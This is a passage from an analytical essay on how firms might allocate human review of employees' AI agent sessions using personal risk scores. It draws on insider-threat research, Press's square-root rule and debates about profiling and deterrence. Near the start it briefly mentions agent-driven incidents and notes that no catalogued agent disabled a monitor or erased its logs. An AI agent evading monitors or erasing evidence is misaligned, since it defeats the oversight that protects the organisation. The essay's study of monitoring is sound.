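So it catches 83% of person-driven incidents, up from 20%. It still catches 20% of agent-driven incidents, because it is reading the same number of sessions and these incidents are spread evenly among them. If *p* is the share of all incidents that are person-driven, the share the firm catches is

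0.83*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*).

This is about 33% if a fifth of incidents are person-driven and 70% if four fifths are. In both cases the firm does better than by choosing at random, but the size of the gain depends on the share of incidents that are person-driven, which nobody has measured well.

The average also obscures a shift in review from other employees' agents to those of high scorers. An agent that goes wrong for a high scorer is now certain to have a reviewer, while for everyone else the chance falls from 20% to 13%. This matters because agents' misbehaviour is often easy to catch if someone looks. No agent in the 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the catalogue relies largely on public reports, and worse incidents may have gone unnoticed.

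Real scores are imperfect. Suppose the 8% of staff whom the score picks out cause only 40% of person-driven incidents. The firm then catches 48% of person-driven incidents, and if these make up a fifth of all incidents, the share of all incidents it catches falls to 26%. A score no better than chance would bring that share back to 20%, because using it amounts to choosing at random. Judged only by the number of incidents caught, such a score does no harm in this example.

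That changes if trusted staff hold the widest access. Suppose 10% of staff are administrators with clean records, and their agents cause half of the harmful agent-driven incidents because they can reach more. None of these administrators is a high scorer, so the firm reads only 13% of their sessions and catches 17% of agent-driven incidents instead of 20%. If a fifth of all incidents are person-driven, the 8% of staff with high scores would have to cause about 22% of the person-driven incidents for the firm to catch as many incidents overall as it would with random review.

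The firm can avoid this loss by reviewing all of the administrators' sessions as well. The two groups together run 18% of sessions, which leaves 2 percentage points for reviewing everyone else's sessions. The table compares the options.

| How the firm chooses sessions | Person-driven incidents caught | Agent-driven incidents caught | Total if a fifth are person-driven | Total if four fifths are person-driven |
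|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| By an accurate score | 83% | 20% | 33% | 70% |
| By a score that finds half as much | 48% | 20% | 26% | 42% |
| By an accurate score, if administrators' agents cause half of agent-driven incidents | 83% | 17% | 30% | 69% |
| By the same score plus all administrators' sessions | 83% | 56% | 61% | 77% |

The figures for administrators are invented, and the gain would be smaller if administrators ran more sessions than other people. The gain for high scorers would shrink in the same way. If the high-scoring 8% ran a quarter of all sessions, the firm could not read all of those sessions even if it read nothing else, and it would catch at most 64% of person-driven incidents. The table also counts every incident equally, although an administrator's agent can usually do much more damage than a trainee's. A firm that cared about the size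 of its losses would have even more reason to read administrators' sessions, even if their records were clean.

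## How well can a score find the few people who cause harm?

The firm in the last example had a score that picked out exactly the 8% of staff who caused most person-driven incidents. Real scores also flag people who will never cause harm. Deliberate harm by employees is so rare that even a very good score would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged as a likely thief. Such a score could still help an analyst choose between two agents that had done the same thing. Scores do better with carelessness, which is more common and which some people repeat, though probably not as much as vendors' figures suggest.

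### How rare are harmful insiders?

To interpret a score, an employer needs to know what share of its staff will cause harm in a year. The best-known sources measure other things. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), for example, reports shares of breaches rather than shares of staff. Privilege misuse, in which people abuse access they hold for their work, accounted for 3% of breaches, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. Miscellaneous errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, accounted for 8%, down from 12% in 2025 and 25% in 2024. These shares could have fallen even if employees behaved as before, because system intrusion, which is mostly hacking by outsiders, grew from 36% to 61% of breaches over the same period.

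Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that insiders had a part in 12% of breaches, whether deliberately or by accident. Even deliberate misuse is often not malicious. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists convenience as the most common motive (60%), as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home, followed by financial gain (33%). If money was the motive in a third of the 3% of breaches that involved deliberate misuse, that would be about 1% of all breaches, or some 220 of the more than 22,000 that Verizon studied. This can't be turned into a rate per employee, because nobody knows how many people work at all the organisations that could have appeared in the data.

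*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) describes a study of 354 organisations. DTEX, which sells insider risk software, sponsored the study, which counts attacks by outsiders with stolen credentials as insider incidents. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports that negligent or mistaken insiders caused an average of 13.8 incidents per organisation a year. If a different person caused each one, they would make up about 0.14% of staff in a company of 10,000 and 1.4% in a company of 1,000. But every organisation in the study had suffered at least one material incident, so the average leaves out companies that had none.

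The US government comes closest to watching a whole population. It enrols people with security clearances in continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks instead of a reinvestigation every few years. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, the checks produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, or about 4.5 a year at that pace. An alert is only a reason to look at someone, and a person flagged for an unpaid debt may never leak anything. ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and rated 92% of them low risk and 2% high risk. That is more alerts than the department has employees, so it must count alerts much more broadly than the article does.

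None of these sources gives the share of employees who do deliberate harm in a year. One in 1,000 is a plausible round figure, but the true share could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### What a flag means when harm is rare

In the earlier company of 10,000 people, the score flags 80% of the harmful people and 5% of the rest. If only 10 employees, not 20, will use an agent to do harm this year, the score flags about 508 people, of whom only 8 (1.6%) are harmful. A flagged employee is still about 75 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, whose chance is 0.02%. The score is very informative, but most of the people it flags are harmless because so few employees are harmful to begin with.

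The same score looks very different when the behaviour it predicts is more common:

| Harmful people among 10,000 | Harmful people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 500 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 480 | 384 | 476 | 45% |

The figure in the last row comes from Cyentia Institute's *Exposing Human Risk*, an analysis of Mimecast's data, which estimates that 48 in 1,000 employees click on at least one real phishing email in a year. A score this accurate would be right about nearly half of the people it flagged as likely to click. An employer that judged the score by how well it predicted phishing clicks would therefore badly overestimate how often it was right about theft.

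The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie detector tests of staff at US government laboratories. Its example also has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than the Council thought polygraphs could achieve. This index, now usually called the AUC, is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee. A coin toss would score 0.5.

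If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail it, and only 0.5% of them are spies. If they set it to flag fewer people, only 41 fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The Council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

The company's risk score catches as many harmful people as the Council's hypothetical polygraph but raises only a third as many false alarms, so it must be considerably better. If the scores of harmful and harmless people both follow bell curves of the same width, catching 80% of the harmful people while flagging 5% of the harmless ones requires an AUC of about 0.96.

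The Council advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a trigger for further investigation and never as the basis for a personnel decision. It pointed out that doctors accept weak screening tests when a more accurate test can follow, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up. With an AI agent, however, an analyst can follow up by reading its log, which records which files the agent opened and where it sent them, although it may not record why. The Council's objection is therefore weaker against a score that only sets the order of review than against one that blocks work.

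Even follow-up is a burden when there are many false positives. The National Research Council warned that an agency must then either stall the careers of loyal employees or pay for long investigations. Continuous vetting has run into the problem of long investigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that pending cases in which an alert needed further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 within one quarter. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors, whose staff make up about a quarter of those enrolled in the main vetting service, have pressed the government to say how long alerts take to resolve.

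### Combining the score with what the agent did

An analyst rarely has only a score to go on. Suppose that in the course of the year half of the harmful people's agents do something suspicious, such as exporting a whole customer database, and so do 5% of the harmless people's agents. The action is then ten times likelier to come from a harmful person. In the company of 10,000, the numbers work out as follows:

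| Deploying person | Harmful, and agent exported the database | Harmless, and agent exported the database | Chance that the person is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| Not flagged | 1 | 475 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Among flagged people, the odds of harm start at 8 to 500. Evidence that is ten times as likely to come from a harmful person as from a harmless one raises them to 80 to 500. For unflagged people, the odds start at 2 to 9,490, and the same evidence raises them to only 20 to 9,490.

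An analyst with time to read 29 of the 505 logs would find four of the five people who cause harm if she started with the highest scorers, but most likely none if she chose at random. This is the strongest argument for score-based monitoring. When two agents do exactly the same thing, as Maya's and David's did, the action can be about 65 times as likely to indicate harm in one case as in the other, and it would be odd for monitoring to ignore that difference.

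The calculation works only if the score and the suspicious action are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the company's score is high for people who export a lot of data. Many of them are salespeople who have good reasons to export it and now use an agent to do so. If half of the harmless people with high scores have agents that export the database, the analyst will find 4 harmful and 250 harmless people behind the flagged exports. The chance of harm is 1.6%, the same as before the agent did anything. She will think the high score and the suspicious export are two reasons to worry, although both show only that the person exports a lot of data.

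This mistake is easy to make with insider risk products, because they often build scores from the same kinds of downloads and uploads that set off their alerts. A score from a different source, such as a history of ignored security warnings, would add more information. An employer could check for the problem by comparing how often harmless people with high and low scores set off the alert.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this approach. The researchers ranked security alerts in eight datasets, from one company network and four test networks, by signs such as rarity and the number of different alerts that concerned the same user or machine within a short time. The best combinations of these signs had an average AUC of 0.92, against 0.72 for a ranking by severity alone. So it does help to consider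 an alert alongside other recent alerts about the same person or machine. But the researchers left out extra risk weights for particular users because they considered such weights largely subjective. They also chose to score alerts rather than people, reasoning that an analyst who sees a high personal score has to go through the underlying alerts anyway to find out why.

Agents' actions can also reveal problems without any personal score. *ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for AI agents at a large organisation, in which automated filters sent suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these sessions to be real problems, 17% correctly detected but not malicious, and 49% false alarms. The real problems most often involved exposed credentials, which are usually a sign of carelessness, so the 34% isn't comparable with the 14% for deliberate harm. Most of the 17%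 came from the organisation's own security testers, whose job is to behave like attackers. Knowing the job titles of the people who deployed those agents would have saved the analysts time, without any need for risk scores.

### Tests on a real company's data

Researchers rarely get to test insider detection on real employees, because few companies share logs of their employees' computer activity, and those that do can't say which employees are harmful. The US defence research agency DARPA partly solved this by obtaining the activity logs of about 5,500 people at an undisclosed company, with names removed. An independent team of experts then added invented attacks to some of their logs. The researchers who built the detection system, PRODIGAL, learned which logs contained attacks only after submitting their results.

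*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports on the first two months, in which about 0.2% of users had an attack in their records. One method compared each person's month with everyone else's and placed all six of October's targets in the top 5%. This is an excellent result, but only six of the roughly 275 people in that top 5%, or 2%, were targets. Other methods did much worse. Across the methods and months listed in the paper, the AUC ranges from below 0.3, much worse than guessing, to 0.98.

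An employer has to choose a detection method before knowing which will work best. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), Goldberg, Young and colleagues therefore tested a way to combine many detectors automatically, using 16 months of data with 54 inserted attacks. Each detector scored every user's activity each day. The combined ranking's monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and averaged about 0.85. The best single detector each month usually did slightly better, but which detector was best changed from month to month. Detectors the team had designed for a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as intellectual property theft, generally did worse than the combination.

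If a score for people had an AUC of 0.85 and followed the same bell curves as before, catching 80% of the harmful people would mean flagging about 27% of the harmless ones. In the company of 10,000, the score would flag about 2,660 harmless people to find 8 harmful ones.

However, the AUC can understate how useful a ranking is, because it measures the whole list and an analyst reads only the top. In October 2012, the inserted attacks included two in which a group of three colleagues secretly prepared to start a rival company. The best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th out of about 150,000 days of user activity. An analyst who read the first 17 entries would have had a lead on both groups and could then have looked for the other conspirators. Goldberg and colleagues identified that detector as the best only afterwards, but the combined ranking also placed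 several of the inserted days very near the top that month.

The false alarm rates are uncertain because the researchers treated all the company's real activity as innocent, so a real thief near the top of the list would have counted as a false alarm. Goldberg and colleagues say they could not measure the true rate.

PRODIGAL's tests show that software can often spot a theft from the activity that makes up the theft. A deploying person's risk score is supposed to predict, from that person's past conduct, what their agent will do months later. The tests also can't show whether such predictions work, because the experts put invented attacks into the records of people whose jobs suited the story. Nothing those people had really done earlier could have hinted at the attacks. If anything, the tests support scoring what agents do.

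### Tests on simulated companies

Most other research uses the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University generated by computer. A popular version covers 1,000 imaginary employees over 17 months, and *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) reports that 70 of them are malicious. That is 7%, or 70 times the rate in the company of 10,000. If a score flagged 80% of harmful people and 5% of harmless ones, about 55% of the people it flagged in the simulation would be harmful, compared with about 1.6% in the company.

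Other versions have a similar problem. Harrell, Master and Dietz (2023), in *Adaptive Detection and Policy Transformation for Insider Threats*, tested a risk score on about 2,000 simulated users, 40 of them malicious. They measured success by how many of the 40 appeared among the 40 highest scores. A real employer would not know how many users were malicious, and so would not know how many of the highest scores to check.

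The simulated employees in CERT also seem to be unrealistically easy to catch. *Chimera* (2025) describes a newer simulation in which language models act as the staff of three 20-person organisations and carry out 15 attacks modelled on real cases while doing their ordinary work. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the newer data. F1 reaches 1 only when a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms.

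Flynt built another simulated company and had ten language models look for insiders in its logs. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts differed a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised before reaching them. In one scenario, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in as that employee. The better models cleared the employee. The others detected the attack but misclassified the employee, so a risk score that relied on them would have gone up for the victim.

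*AI-Driven IRM* (Koli, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the security company Vectoredge, reports that their AI-based score reduced false positives by 59%. They first trained it on CERT data that they had labelled with their own older scoring rules, so the result may partly reflect agreement between two of the company's products. The older rules also show how arbitrary a score can be. In the paper's example, a junior employee who moves five files outside working hours, from an unknown address and on an unapproved device, scores 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the usual alert threshold of 0.3. An administrator who did the same would score between 0.175 and 0.315, because the rules discount the scores of people with high privileges, whose accounts can do the most damage.

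A score can also depend on who someone is when it is meant to measure what they did. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined a detector that reads a written record of each simulated employee's day and scores it higher the harder it is to predict. The record includes a profile with the person's place in the organisation and made-up personality traits. Scores based on the whole record ranked an insider's days of misuse above the same person's ordinary days 68% of the time. Scores based only on behaviour did so 85% of the time, and scores based only on the profile did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

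Angdembay also gave the detector one person's activity with another person's profile. The detector predicted the same activity less accurately, so identical conduct could look more suspicious because of the profile attached to it. These results suggest that an employer should ask a vendor how well its score performs without the personal details. They don't show that real personality traits are useless for prediction, because the traits in the data are invented.

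Detection is even harder in real logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested several detection methods on CERT and then on authentication records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 1.05 billion events over 58 days and include 169 cases of activity by a team of hired attackers. On CERT, combining several signals kept half of the simpler methods' detections and cut false alarms to a fiftieth. On the Los Alamos records, none of the methods found any of the cases when limited to 10 or even 100 false alarms a day. Adding another model produced one useful alert, which covered 19 of the cases. A company that also had email and file records would probably do better, and the hired attackers were imitating intruders rather than disloyal staff. Still, the gap between results on simulated and real data is large enough that an employer should give little weight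 to a vendor's results on CERT alone.

### Do the same people cause incidents again?

Mimecast's figure of 8% of people and 80% of incidents seems to avoid these difficulties because it comes from real employees, but its exact meaning is unclear. Bailey writes of incidents, while Mimecast's *The State of Human Risk 2026 Report* (2026) attributes 80% of "security risk" to the 8%. If "risk" means the total of Mimecast's own scores, the figure describes those scores and not the harm. The figure may also predate the report, since Elevate Security, which Mimecast later bought, had already advertised a product for the "historical 8% of people most likely to create worst-case security incidents".

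Even if Mimecast's figure does describe incidents, it could be a product of chance. If 100 incidents fell at random on 1,000 equally risky employees, about 95 people would account for all of them, because a few people would have more than one. About 75 people, or 7.5% of the staff, would account for 80 of the incidents, which is close to Mimecast's figure.

The result depends on how common incidents are. If there were 1,000 incidents instead of 100, chance alone would spread 80% of them over about 43% of the staff, so finding 80% among only 8% of staff would be strong evidence that people differ. The claim therefore means little without the number of incidents per employee, and the malware figures have the same problem. Mimecast's *High Risk Users and Where to Find Them* attributes 92% of malware events to 3% of users, and the newer analysis by the Cyentia Institute attributes 92% to 1%.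 But 98% of users in the newer analysis had no malware, so the other 2% had all of it, whether through carelessness or bad luck.

A score's usefulness depends on whether the same people cause incidents in the next period. In the company where all employees are identical, the 75 unlucky people would cause about 7.5% of the following year's incidents, like any other 75. If they instead caused 80% again, a list of their names would be very useful. The real share is presumably somewhere in between.

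In the Cyentia Institute's phishing data, 48 of every 1,000 people click on a real phishing email in a year, and nine of those 48 click more than once. If everyone were equally likely to click, only about one person would click more than once, so some people are more likely to click than others.

But most of next year's clicks would still come from people with no clicks this year. Assume that each person has a steady average rate of *r* clicks a year, which may vary between people. The chance that someone has no clicks this year is *e*⁻ʳ, so the expected number of clicks next year from people with none this year is *re*⁻ʳ per employee. This is also the chance of exactly one click this year. So whatever the mix of careful and careless people, employees with no clicks this year should produce about 39 clicks next year, because 39 employees clicked exactly once this year.

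The nine repeat clickers made at least 18 clicks, so the total for the year was at least 57, or 66 if they averaged three each. Next year's total should be about the same, and 39 of those clicks, or roughly 60 to 70%, would come from people with a clean record. The 48 people on the list would cause the remaining 30 to 40%, which is far below 80% but still a large share for 4.8% of the staff. That share would justify giving them extra attention if attention were scarce.

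Even this estimate probably overstates how well a score can rate people. Some of the repeat clicks may have come in a single bad week, which would be weak evidence of how someone will behave the following year. People also receive different amounts of phishing. The Cyentia Institute found that executives, salespeople and board members receive the most, while laboratory staff receive the least but are the most likely to click on what they get. A count of clicks could therefore rate a cautious sales director as riskier than a careless chemist.

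The same analysis found that people prone to clicking cut their click rate by an average of 25% after training, while low-risk users' rate did not change. Training may work on those who need it, but people picked out after an unusually bad year also tend to have a better one next time even if the company does nothing, because part of the bad year was bad luck. For the same reason, a company that flags someone with a high risk score and watches her agents closely would tend to see fewer incidents than before, which would make the score look like a successful warning.

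An employer could test its own score by recording everyone's risk level on 31 December and counting incidents over the following year. It would have to review a random sample of agents from every level, because watching high scorers more closely would by itself turn up more incidents among them. A large company might get a useful answer about careless mistakes within a year or two, but deliberate harm would take much longer because so few people cause it. The company of 10,000 has ten harmful people a year, and a score that catches only half of them on average would flag eight or more by luck in about one year out of 18. A company of 1,000 has one such person a year and might never learn whether its score worked.

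## If the score is accurate, how much more should high scorers' agents be watched?

Suppose a company had a score that picked out exactly the 8% of people who carry 80% of the risk, so that each high scorer was 46 times as likely to cause harm as anyone else. If the company were looking for one person who would go on doing harm until a random check found them, the fastest plan would be to review high scorers' agents about seven times as often as everyone else's. Reviewing them 46 times as often, in proportion to their risk, would take as long on average as ignoring the score. The best ratio also depends on how many chances reviewers have to catch the person and on how people respond to being watched.

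### The square-root rule

The computational scientist William Press derived this result in his 2009 paper *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, with airport screening in mind. In his model, a population contains exactly one wrongdoer, and the authorities know the probability *p*ᵢ that each person *i* is the wrongdoer. They check people at random, selecting person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ on each check. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Press asked which values of *q*ᵢ minimize the average number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer.

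If the wrongdoer is person *i*, finding them takes 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Nobody knows who the wrongdoer is, so the expected number of checks is the average of 1/*q*ᵢ over everyone, weighted by *p*ᵢ:

∑ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ.

Moving a tiny share *ε* of the checks from person *j* to person *i* shortens the expected search by about *εp*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ² and lengthens it by about *εp*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ². If the two amounts differ, the authorities can shorten the search by moving checks one way or the other. At the best allocation, *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ² must therefore be the same for everyone, so *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. For example, someone nine times as likely as another person to be the wrongdoer gets three times as many checks.

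Because the *q*ᵢ add up to 1, each one equals √*p*ᵢ / ∑√*p*ⱼ, and the expected number of checks is (∑√*p*ⱼ)². Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* to prove that no other allocation gives a lower expected number of checks.

In a company of 1,000, each of the 80 high scorers has a probability of 0.8/80 = 0.01, and each of the other 920 has a probability of 0.2/920 ≈ 0.000217. The square roots are 0.1 and about 0.0147, so a high scorer gets about 6.8 times as many checks as anyone else. The expected number of checks is

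(80 × 0.1 + 920 × 0.01474)² ≈ 21.56² ≈ 465.

The table compares this with checking everyone equally and with checking people in proportion to their risk. In the last column, the company still believes high scorers carry 80% of the risk, but they actually carry 40%.

| How the company allocates checks | Average checks to find a high scorer | Average checks to find anyone else | Overall average | Overall average if the score is half as good |
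|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 100 | 4,600 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| By the square-root rule | 216 | 1,463 | 465 | 964 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk finds a high-scoring wrongdoer quickly, but in the 20% of cases where the wrongdoer has a low score, the search takes long enough to cancel out the gain. Press explains that this method keeps rechecking the same innocent people. By the thousandth check, each high scorer has been checked about ten times. The square-root rule gives high scorers 37% of the checks instead of 80%. It is also much safer if the company has overestimated how accurate its score is. When that error makes the proportional method take almost three times as long as equal checks, the square-root rule is still slightly faster than equal checks.

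### What changes when the assumptions change

Press assumed that nobody keeps track of who has already been checked, which is roughly true of airport checkpoints, but an employer can keep records. If one check settles whether someone is the wrongdoer, the fastest method is to check each person once, from the highest score down. In the example, this takes about 140 checks on average, against about 500 in random order. But an agent's clean log from March is weak evidence of what the agent will do in April, so a company that monitors agents all year has to keep rechecking the same people. Its problem is therefore closer to the one Press studied.

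Reviewers also miss some wrongdoing. If a check of person *i* would reveal the wrongdoing with probability *s*ᵢ, the best *q*ᵢ is proportional to √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ). If reviewers miss half of all wrongdoing, regardless of who did it, the search takes twice as long, but the company should still divide its checks in the same way. The division changes only if some people's wrongdoing is harder to recognise. Suppose reviewers are four times as likely to spot a theft in a salesperson's log as in an engineer's. An engineer with the same risk score should then get twice as many checks. Press concedes that this seems counter-intuitive, since more checks go to the people whose wrongdoing each check is less likely to reveal.

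The number of sessions matters for a similar reason. Hoogstrate and Klaassen point out that frequent flyers pass through checkpoints more often, so they should have a lower chance of being searched each time. Similarly, only one of a thief's many agent sessions might show the theft. If two employees are equally risky but one runs four times as many sessions, the rule implies that reviewers should be half as likely to read each of that employee's sessions. They would still read twice as many of that employee's sessions as of the other's.

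Hoogstrate and Klaassen's model assumes exactly one wrongdoer, but if there are several and the company keeps checking after it finds one, the same rule minimises the total time they spend undetected. The company can also take potential harm into account. If an administrator could do 100 times as much harm per week as a trainee with the same score, the company would minimise expected harm by checking the administrator ten times as often. But the model has no false alarms, so it leaves out the time reviewers would spend investigating innocent people.

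### One chance to catch someone, or many

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had minimised the wrong thing. An airport has one chance to stop a bomber, so it should minimise the probability that the bomber gets through, and how many checks it takes to find him eventually is beside the point. If *q*ᵢ is now the chance of checking person *i* in each round, and the wrongdoer passes through *L* rounds, the probability of escape is

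∑ *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)ᴸ.

With only one round of checks, the best method is to check the people with the highest probabilities until the checks run out. In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 passengers. The bomber escapes 75% of the time if the airport chooses passengers at random, 34% of the time if it uses the square-root rule, and 15% of the time if it checks those with the highest probabilities.

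With more rounds, however, the best allocation moves towards equal checks. After several rounds, reviewers have very probably caught the wrongdoer if that person is a high scorer, so most of the remaining danger comes from the people they check less. The table applies Meng's formula to the company of 1,000, assuming that its reviewers can cover 200 people's agents each week and would recognise the wrongdoing in any week.

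| Weeks in which reviewers could catch the wrongdoer | High scorers reviewed each week | Others reviewed each week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 76% | 15% | 5.1 |
| 12 | 42% | 18% | 2.3 |
| 52 | 25% | 20% | 1.3 |

The right ratio therefore depends on the kind of harm. A company that wants to stop an agent from exporting the whole customer database has one chance to catch it, and should concentrate its reviews on the high scorers. If the concern is an employee whose agent leaks a few records a week, the company has many chances and can spread its reviews much more evenly.

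Capacity also matters. If the company could review only 80 people a week, the one-chance method would use every review on high scorers and never catch a wrongdoer with a low score. Over 12 weeks, a wrongdoer would escape 20% of the time under this method, compared with about 10% under the square-root rule. After 20 weeks, even random selection would work better than reviewing only high scorers.

Police data give some support to concentrating on high-risk people when each check is a single chance to find something. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people they stopped. They could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by frisking only people who were likely to be armed. But searching one group more often doesn't always find more. Feigenberg and Miller found in *Racial Disparities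 in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency* that Texas troopers could search motorists of every race at the same rate without finding less contraband. Neither result accounts for how people might change their behaviour if police practice changed.

### When people respond to being watched

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* that profiling can increase total crime even if the profile is accurate. When police have a fixed number of officers, searching one group more means searching everyone else less. The first group may commit fewer crimes, but the others have less reason to fear getting caught and may commit more. The total depends on the size of each group and how strongly it responds, which Harcourt calls its elasticity. Shalizi points out in *Harcourt contra divinationem* that the people outside the profile are usually the majority, so a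 small change in their behaviour can outweigh a large change among the people the police target.

The same thing could happen in a company. Suppose reviewers read 20% of each person's agent sessions. High scorers cause 80 incidents a year and other people cause 20. The company then starts reading all of the high scorers' sessions and only 13% of the rest. Other people take more shortcuts, such as having their agents send files to personal accounts, and now cause 24 incidents a year. The table shows two ways high scorers might respond.

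| | Equal review | High scorers barely respond | High scorers respond strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers' incidents | 80 | 77 | 60 |
| Other people's incidents | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Total incidents | 100 | 101 | 84 |
| Incidents that reviewers read | 20 | 80 | 63 |

In the middle column, the number of incidents rises very slightly, but reviewers find four times as many as before, and the number nobody reads falls from 80 to 21. If reviewers can limit the damage by finding an incident early, the company is much better off. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, accepts that profiling catches more offenders at first, but his objection is about the longer term.

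With a score this accurate, total incidents also rise only if high scorers hardly respond to the extra review. Because they cause four times as many incidents as everyone else, the percentage increase among other people has to be more than four times the percentage decrease among high scorers. That condition is hard to meet, since high scorers' chance of review has risen fivefold while everyone else's has fallen by only about a third. With a weaker score, total incidents are more likely to rise. If high scorers caused only 40% of incidents, a percentage increase among other people two thirds as large as the percentage decrease among high scorers would cancel the benefit.

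How people actually respond is largely unknown. *Minority Report Leon Neyfakh on Risk* (2011), a blog post that restates the argument, suggests that groups with higher offending rates probably respond less to punishment. This seems plausible for careless high scorers, because someone who doesn't notice a mistake can't be deterred from making it, but the same is true of careless low scorers. Harcourt acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that the police search data he uses don't measure elasticity. The criminologist Peter Moskos therefore finds the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice", while Shalizi thinks the lack of evidence counts against those who want to profile. The uncertainty gives employers a reason to measure how total incidents change, not just how many the reviewers find.

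### The economists' reply

Economists had already built models in which offenders respond to the police. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, studied Maryland, where police were much more likely to search Black motorists' cars than white motorists'. In their model, officers who only want to find drugs keep searching one group more until searches of both groups are equally likely to succeed. A lower success rate for searches of Black motorists would suggest prejudice. The Maryland data were consistent with no prejudice against Black motorists.

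Harcourt answers that the police should try to reduce crime rather than maximise successful searches. His own illustration of the economists' model shows how much these aims can differ. Two groups start with offending rates of 1.5 and 1 per 100 million people, and the police search 10% of each. When the police instead search 18% of the first group and 5% of the second, both groups offend at a rate of 1.3. Harcourt describes this as a reduction in total offending. But the rate falls by 0.2 in the first group and rises by 0.3 in the second, so the total falls only if the first group makes up more than 60% of the population.

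The economists largely agree that this can happen. In the working paper version of *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles and colleagues show that requiring police to ignore race can sometimes make them more effective against drugs. Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, gives exact conditions under which more equal policing reduces crime. They depend on how legal earning opportunities are distributed in each group, because these determine how many people a slightly higher risk of getting caught would deter. Extra review in a company would likewise deter most where many people were undecided about breaking a rule, and those people need not have the highest scores.

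Manski (2005), in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, asks what to do when nobody knows the size of these effects. His planner knows only that searching a group more never makes it offend more. The planner first rules out any policy that another policy would beat whatever the size of the effect. From the rest, the planner can choose the policy with the best worst case, or the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy in hindsight is smallest. An employer who reasoned this way would be wary of leaving most of its staff unwatched, because the result could be very bad if those people responded strongly to the lack of monitoring. People can also adapt to a known profile. Persico and Todd (2004), in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, model drivers who change some of their characteristics to avoid attention.

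Spreading a low rate of review evenly across everyone else may not deter them. Suppose people take care only when there is at least a 30% chance that someone will read their agent's log, and reviewers can read 20% of sessions. Reading 20% of everyone's sessions would deter nobody. If the company instead picked two thirds of its teams at random each month and announced that it would read 30% of their sessions, it would deter those teams with the same number of reviews. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

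### A moderate difference and a minimum for everyone

If a company can review a fifth of its people each week and reviewers have up to about three months to catch a wrongdoer, these models support reviewing high scorers' agents between two and eight times as often as other people's. The upper end of that range suits harm that happens all at once. The lower end suits slow leaks, and is also safer if the company doubts its score or if close review damages trust. *Assessing benefits, costs, and disparate racial impacts of confrontational proactive policing* (Manski and Nagin, 2017) weighs public safety against community trust in a formal model. The square-root rule doesn't account for the trust of the harmless people it singles out.

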